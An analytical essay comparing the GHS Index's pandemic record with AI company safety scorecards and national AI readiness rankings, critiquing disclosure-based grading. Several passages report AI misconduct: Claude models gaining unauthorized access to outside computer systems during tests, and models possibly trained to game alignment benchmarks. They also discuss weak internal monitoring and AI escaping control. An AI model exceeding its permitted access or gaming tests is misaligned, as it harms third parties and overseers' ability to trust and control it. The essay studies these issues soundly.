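In a 2020 reply to their critics, the makers of the GHS Index wrote that its scores "cannot and do not predict" how countries respond to outbreaks or how many people die. They described the index as a snapshot of capacities. They also urged researchers to examine individual indicators, since a country with a high total could score low on the things that most affected deaths.

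The index's makers had never published a forecast of deaths, and they had warned from the start that no country was fully prepared. But calling one country "most prepared" and another "least prepared" implies that the first should do better in the same emergency. If higher-ranked countries did no better, a health minister would have little reason to pay for the capacities on the list.

The makers' own conduct is also hard to reconcile with the defence. In the same reply, they argued for ranking countries partly because the media pick up league tables, which puts pressure on decision-makers. That may work on governments near the bottom, but those at the top receive praise instead. The *JAMA* summary says that the index "did not anticipate" a poor response by high-scoring countries, and that the pandemic remained a highly relevant test case for it. Nuzzo and Bell later co-wrote the 183-country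 study, which evaluated the index as a "predictor" of COVID-19 mortality. It is hard to justify accepting the pandemic as a test only when the results are favourable.

### How politicians used the ranking

At a press conference about the virus on 26 February 2020, President Trump cited a Johns Hopkins study and told reporters that "we're rated number one for being prepared" (White House, 2020). He then read out the next nine countries on the list. When a reporter asked about official warnings that the virus would inevitably spread in the United States, he replied that the country was "totally prepared" and referred to the study again. PolitiFact judged that he had cited the ranking accurately but noted that the study also found that no country was fully prepared. The restrictions on laboratory tests remained in force for three more days.

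A member of South Africa's parliament, quoted by Kaiser and colleagues, similarly said that the country's 34th place gave confidence that the government was doing everything in its power to protect the public.

These cases show that politicians quoted the rank to reassure people. Showing that it caused complacency would require evidence that someone delayed or dropped a decision because of it, and Kaiser and colleagues found little evidence that the index played a key part in policymaking anywhere. Trump had other grounds for confidence. In the same remarks he credited his travel restrictions with keeping the risk "very low", and he had already asked Congress for $2.5 billion. The GHS Index project accuses American leaders of overconfidence and of failing to check whether their capacities would work, but does not attribute either to the ranking.

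Britain, which ranked second, offers better evidence of complacency, but no better evidence that the index contributed to it. Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, found that in 2019 people in Britain and abroad widely believed the country was among the best prepared in the world. In her *Chair's statement M1* (2024), she called this belief "dangerously mistaken". She attributes the poor preparation partly to a focus on influenza, an outdated strategy from 2011 and groupthink among advisers.

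The belief that the United Kingdom was well prepared for a pandemic predated the index. *First Witness Statement of Matt Hancock* (2023) describes the briefings Hancock received when he became health secretary in July 2018. One paper from that month, 15 months before the first GHS ranking, described the country as "amongst the global leaders" in preparing for a pandemic. He writes that this reassured him, although he also asked for more detail, and he names the WHO as the authority behind such claims. The National's *Matt Hancock hits out at WHO for failure to plan border controls* (2023) reports his later testimony that being told the country was the best prepared in the world was "quite a significant reassurance". Hancock had an obvious interest in showing that others had misled him, but his account still suggests that official praise can make a minister less cautious, and that in Britain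 the praise did not originate with the index.

Horton cites Britain's second place in the index as a reason people might have thought the country well prepared, and he believes that ministers and advisers had a "false sense of security". But he offers this as a personal opinion, and also connects it with statements by scientific advisers and the mood after Brexit. The ranking may have strengthened an existing belief.

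### The 2021 edition

The makers revised the index in 2021, adding 31 questions on the strength and quality of laboratories, supply chains, national policies and plans, and government effectiveness. The United States came first again, with 75.9 points, and the United Kingdom fell to seventh.

The United States scored 83.5 in 2019 and 75.9 in 2021, but on different sets of questions, so the 7.6-point drop does not measure a loss of capacity. To make the years comparable, the index's makers rescored 2019 with the new questions and the information that was public at the time. The GHS Index project reports that the American score still fell on that basis, but by less than the British score.

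The United States lost points for planning against diseases that spread from animals, for risk communication, and for political and security risks. It gained some for immunisation, publishing surveillance data, investigating cases and exercising its response plans. Britain improved in detection, but large losses in the health-system category offset the gain. Britain also scored lower on cross-border agreements, environmental risks and outside evaluations of its health and veterinary services. Both countries lost points for restricting trade and travel, so the makers had kept that penalty despite the islands' success with closed borders.

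The project does not break down the American lead by question, but the United States probably stayed first in 2021 because the revision changed the questions more than the method. The country still had the laboratories and scientific staff that had put it ahead in 2019, some of the new questions covered laboratories, and strengths could still offset weaknesses in the total. The 2021 edition identified public confidence in government as the most significant American gap at the start of the pandemic. The United States had the highest total in the world despite receiving the lowest possible score on that measure.

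## Do ratings of AI companies and of national AI readiness share these faults?

AI safety scorecards, which grade AI companies on their safety practices, share most of these faults. Their makers rely heavily on what companies publish, average strengths with weaknesses, and give credit for written rules that companies may not follow. They also have no equivalent of COVID-19 deaths to check the grades against. Rankings of national AI readiness have similar problems, and their makers define readiness differently from one another. This comparison is based on the published methods of both kinds of index.

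### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. In a summary, the Future of Life Institute (2026) says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", much as the GHS Index was meant to push governments to close gaps.

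The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the domains closest to their expertise. The indicators within a domain had no fixed weights, so each reviewer decided how much each one counted. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, with plus and minus grades in between.

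| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Lowest domain grade | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

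The institute rounds scores down to the nearest letter grade, so Anthropic's 2.66 falls just short of the 2.7 needed for a B−. The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+, but its results table gives a C, which is consistent with the grading scale.

### Credit for disclosure

Most of the evidence came from documents the companies published about themselves. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety. It also cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

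The institute sent each company a 35-question survey to fill some of the gaps. The five companies that answered took the top five places. xAI, which had answered for every earlier edition, did not answer and fell from fourth to seventh. This resembles the GHS Index, whose scores had a 0.78 correlation with a measure of governments' online services.

Answering the survey may not have caused the higher grades, since a company that takes safety seriously is probably also more willing to describe what it does. Z.ai, the lowest-ranked company to answer, beat Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer, by only 0.01. But answering does earn some credit directly, because completing the survey is one of the 37 indicators.

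Disclosure also has its own domain, information sharing, which makes up a sixth of the total score. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received their best grades in it. Without it, their averages would be about 2.5, 2.2 and 1.8, and their order would not change. Disclosure matters more for the lowest-ranked companies, where reviewers had little to read. On governance, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that there were also no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies.

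METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, reviewed the internal version of a report on misalignment that Anthropic had published in August (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Misalignment means that AI systems act on aims their developers did not intend. The METR team's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But examples withheld from the public version led the team to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than public evidence suggested.

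Monitoring of models inside the company is one of four indicators in the index's existential safety domain, where Anthropic shared the highest grade. METR published its review in October, too late for the index's reviewers to use. In the GHS Index, missing documents usually lowered a country's score, but here the published account made a company look better than the fuller account did.

Even METR's view was incomplete. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review, although it removed nothing. METR had much wider access for its later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR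 could publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't check them against the redacted evidence.

The outside reviews also show how much risk assessments can depend on judgment. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that this risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone grading the company only on whether it had published a risk report would miss both objections.

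### First place with a D+

Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing, a B for governance, a B− for both safety frameworks and current harms, and a C+ for risk assessment. It received a D+ for existential safety, which covers a company's plans and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers found no explicit strategy for this at any of the three leading companies.

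Existential safety counts for a sixth of a company's total score, far more than the 3.1 percent that healthcare access contributed to the GHS Index. Even so, a zero in existential safety would have lowered Anthropic's total only to about 2.4, and the company would still have come first with a C+.

One alternative is to give each company its lowest domain grade. Anthropic and OpenAI would then tie with a D+, Google DeepMind would get a D and the other six would fail. This reflects the idea that one missing part can disable the rest, since good disclosure is little help if nobody can control the system. But it would hide the differences among the six failing companies, including Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth. Existential safety is also every company's lowest or joint lowest grade, so the rule would in effect grade them on that domain alone.

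Letting reviewers choose their own weights is a partial remedy, because an expert, unlike a formula, can decide that a missing safeguard makes the others nearly worthless and grade the whole domain accordingly. Readers can't see whether any reviewer did so, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. A C+ could mean that every reviewer gave a C+, or that one gave a B+ and another a D+.

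### Pledges and conduct

Five of the nine companies have a safety framework, a published set of rules for what the company will do when its models reach dangerous capabilities. The other four received some credit for signing general safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". Half of the ten information-sharing indicators likewise concern joining a voluntary scheme, endorsing a statement or answering the institute's survey.

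Written rules proved weak when companies changed them. Anthropic's framework had committed it to slow or stop development on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control, but the third version dropped that commitment. According to the index, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or voided their pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the change as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

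One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry. Yet Anthropic still had the best grade for its framework, and its overall score hardly changed, from 2.64 in the summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* to 2.66 a year later. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the indicators changed between editions, and Anthropic may have improved in other ways. Still, a company could abandon one of its most important promises without any visible effect on its overall score.

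A company can weaken its safety pledges and still act cautiously. OpenAI and Anthropic had both loosened their written commitments, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents. In the terms used for epidemics, a pledge is capacity and a decision to hold back is response.

It is hard to know how much credit such decisions deserve. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the new framework as necessary for flexibility and listed sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model and supporting a California safety law. Mowshowitz accepts that these were sacrifices, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the company to make them.

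The AI Safety Index does better than the GHS Index at comparing rules with practice. Its risk assessment domain covers tests that companies have run, and reviewers considered how companies treated whistleblowers as well as their written policies. Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. They also noted that outside testers finished testing OpenAI's models only after the company had been using them widely in-house.

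### No outcome to check the grades against

COVID-19 killed people in nearly every country the GHS Index ranked, which provided a test of the index, though a flawed one. Nobody can yet compare AI companies in this way on the catastrophic risks that matter most to their graders, because no such catastrophe has happened. Cotra argues that researchers also lack settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught their models to do well on those benchmarks.

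Counting the incidents that companies disclose may be an imperfect substitute, because a company's search can miss some. In 2026, Anthropic reported several cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' computer systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company found them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth.

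Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those more closely. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. The count had risen from three to four because the company looked harder and found an incident from January. A company that had never searched could have reported no incidents.

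A ranking by disclosed incidents would therefore punish companies for looking for incidents and telling the public about them, much as countries that recorded their COVID-19 deaths more completely looked worse. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August report revealed alarming facts the company did not have to disclose, including an instance of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. Letting outsiders test a model can also add to a company's count of incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, reported a further incident from its own testing of an Anthropic model.

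Researchers could correct for deaths missing from official counts by estimating excess mortality, but there is no such baseline for incidents that AI companies don't disclose. There is also no equivalent of population to divide by, so a fair rate would have to account for how much each company's models are used, what they are allowed to do and how many records someone has checked. The four known incidents all occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, whose supposedly isolated setup was connected to the internet by mistake, so they are not four independent signs of how safe Anthropic is.

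The AI Safety Index counts major incidents, and how the company responded to them, in its current harms domain. This is a sensible way to grade companies, and it draws on lawsuits and journalism as well as what companies admit. But because these incidents already affect the grades, they cannot serve as an independent test of the grades.

Another approach is to test the models themselves. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether common techniques can get around the refusals. Companies can't raise their scores by publishing a policy. But the index covers only one kind of behaviour, and a company whose model refuses dangerous requests from the public may still monitor its own AI agents poorly.

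### What the scorecard does better

The AI Safety Index is less likely than the GHS Index to make its top scorer look safe. Its reviewers grade against absolute standards, so a company doesn't get full marks just for being ahead of the others. No company scored above a C+, and three failed. The United States' top score of 83.5 out of 100 on the GHS Index was much easier to mistake for readiness than a C+ is.

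Early press coverage reflected this. Axios led with the weakened commitments and reported Anthropic's first place together with its C+. A company or politician could still quote the rank alone, as Donald Trump did with the GHS ranking. Kaiser and colleagues observed that the total score mattered most in political discussion of that index, even though its makers had published detailed category scores.

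The Future of Life Institute also acknowledges gaps in its index. Companies rarely disclose how much they spend on protecting their models from theft, so the index does not assess it. Safety culture is hard to document and may count for too little. The institute says the index probably understates current harm because it relies on benchmarks and documented incidents.

### Disagreement between raters

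Other groups grade the same companies and reach different results. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' published safety frameworks, has scored Meta at 21 percent and Google DeepMind at 20 percent. AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's project on what companies do to avert catastrophic risks, scored Meta at 5 percent and Google DeepMind at 20 percent. On the AI Safety Index, Google DeepMind leads Meta by about two-thirds of a letter grade.

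Much of this disagreement probably arises because the raters set out to measure different things. Meta could write a framework about as good as Google DeepMind's and still do far less to prevent a catastrophe. The ratings also come from different dates, and Stein-Perlman last updated AI Lab Watch in September 2025. But a reader who wants to know which company is safer will find Meta slightly ahead on SaferAI's rating and Google DeepMind ahead on the other two.

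The raters are not fully independent of one another either. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, and the evidence behind them, from SaferAI. It also used AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research, though its own reviewers did all the grading. Where the three projects agree, they may be relying on some of the same documents.

### Rankings of countries

National indexes differ even more in purpose. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, ranks governments on their readiness to adopt AI. The Global Index for AI Safety rates 40 countries on their readiness for AI's dangers. A country can do well on the first and badly on the second. Good data, skilled staff and fast computers help a government put AI into public services, but they don't show that it could handle an accident or an attack. Wider use of AI also gives the government more systems that might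 fail.

*The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) shows how a country can gain from plans alone. It ranks 31 jurisdictions on how prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems become sentient. None gets beyond "partially prepared", and the United Kingdom leads with 49 out of 100. Mexico comes 15th, helped by the highest policy environment score of any jurisdiction. That score reflects several AI bills since 2020 and a proposed constitutional amendment to let Congress regulate AI. Bills and proposals are even further from practice than the published plans that earned countries points in the 2019 health index.

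The GHS Index is also used in assessments of AI risk. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) sets out a way to judge how well a country could withstand harm from advanced AI. Its Australian example uses GHS scores for the health system, emergency planning and risk communication, where Australia scores 100 percent. It also mentions gaps that COVID-19 revealed in the country's response arrangements, which helps put the scores in context. Without such evidence, the estimate of a country's readiness for AI would include any credit the GHS Index gave for a plan on paper.
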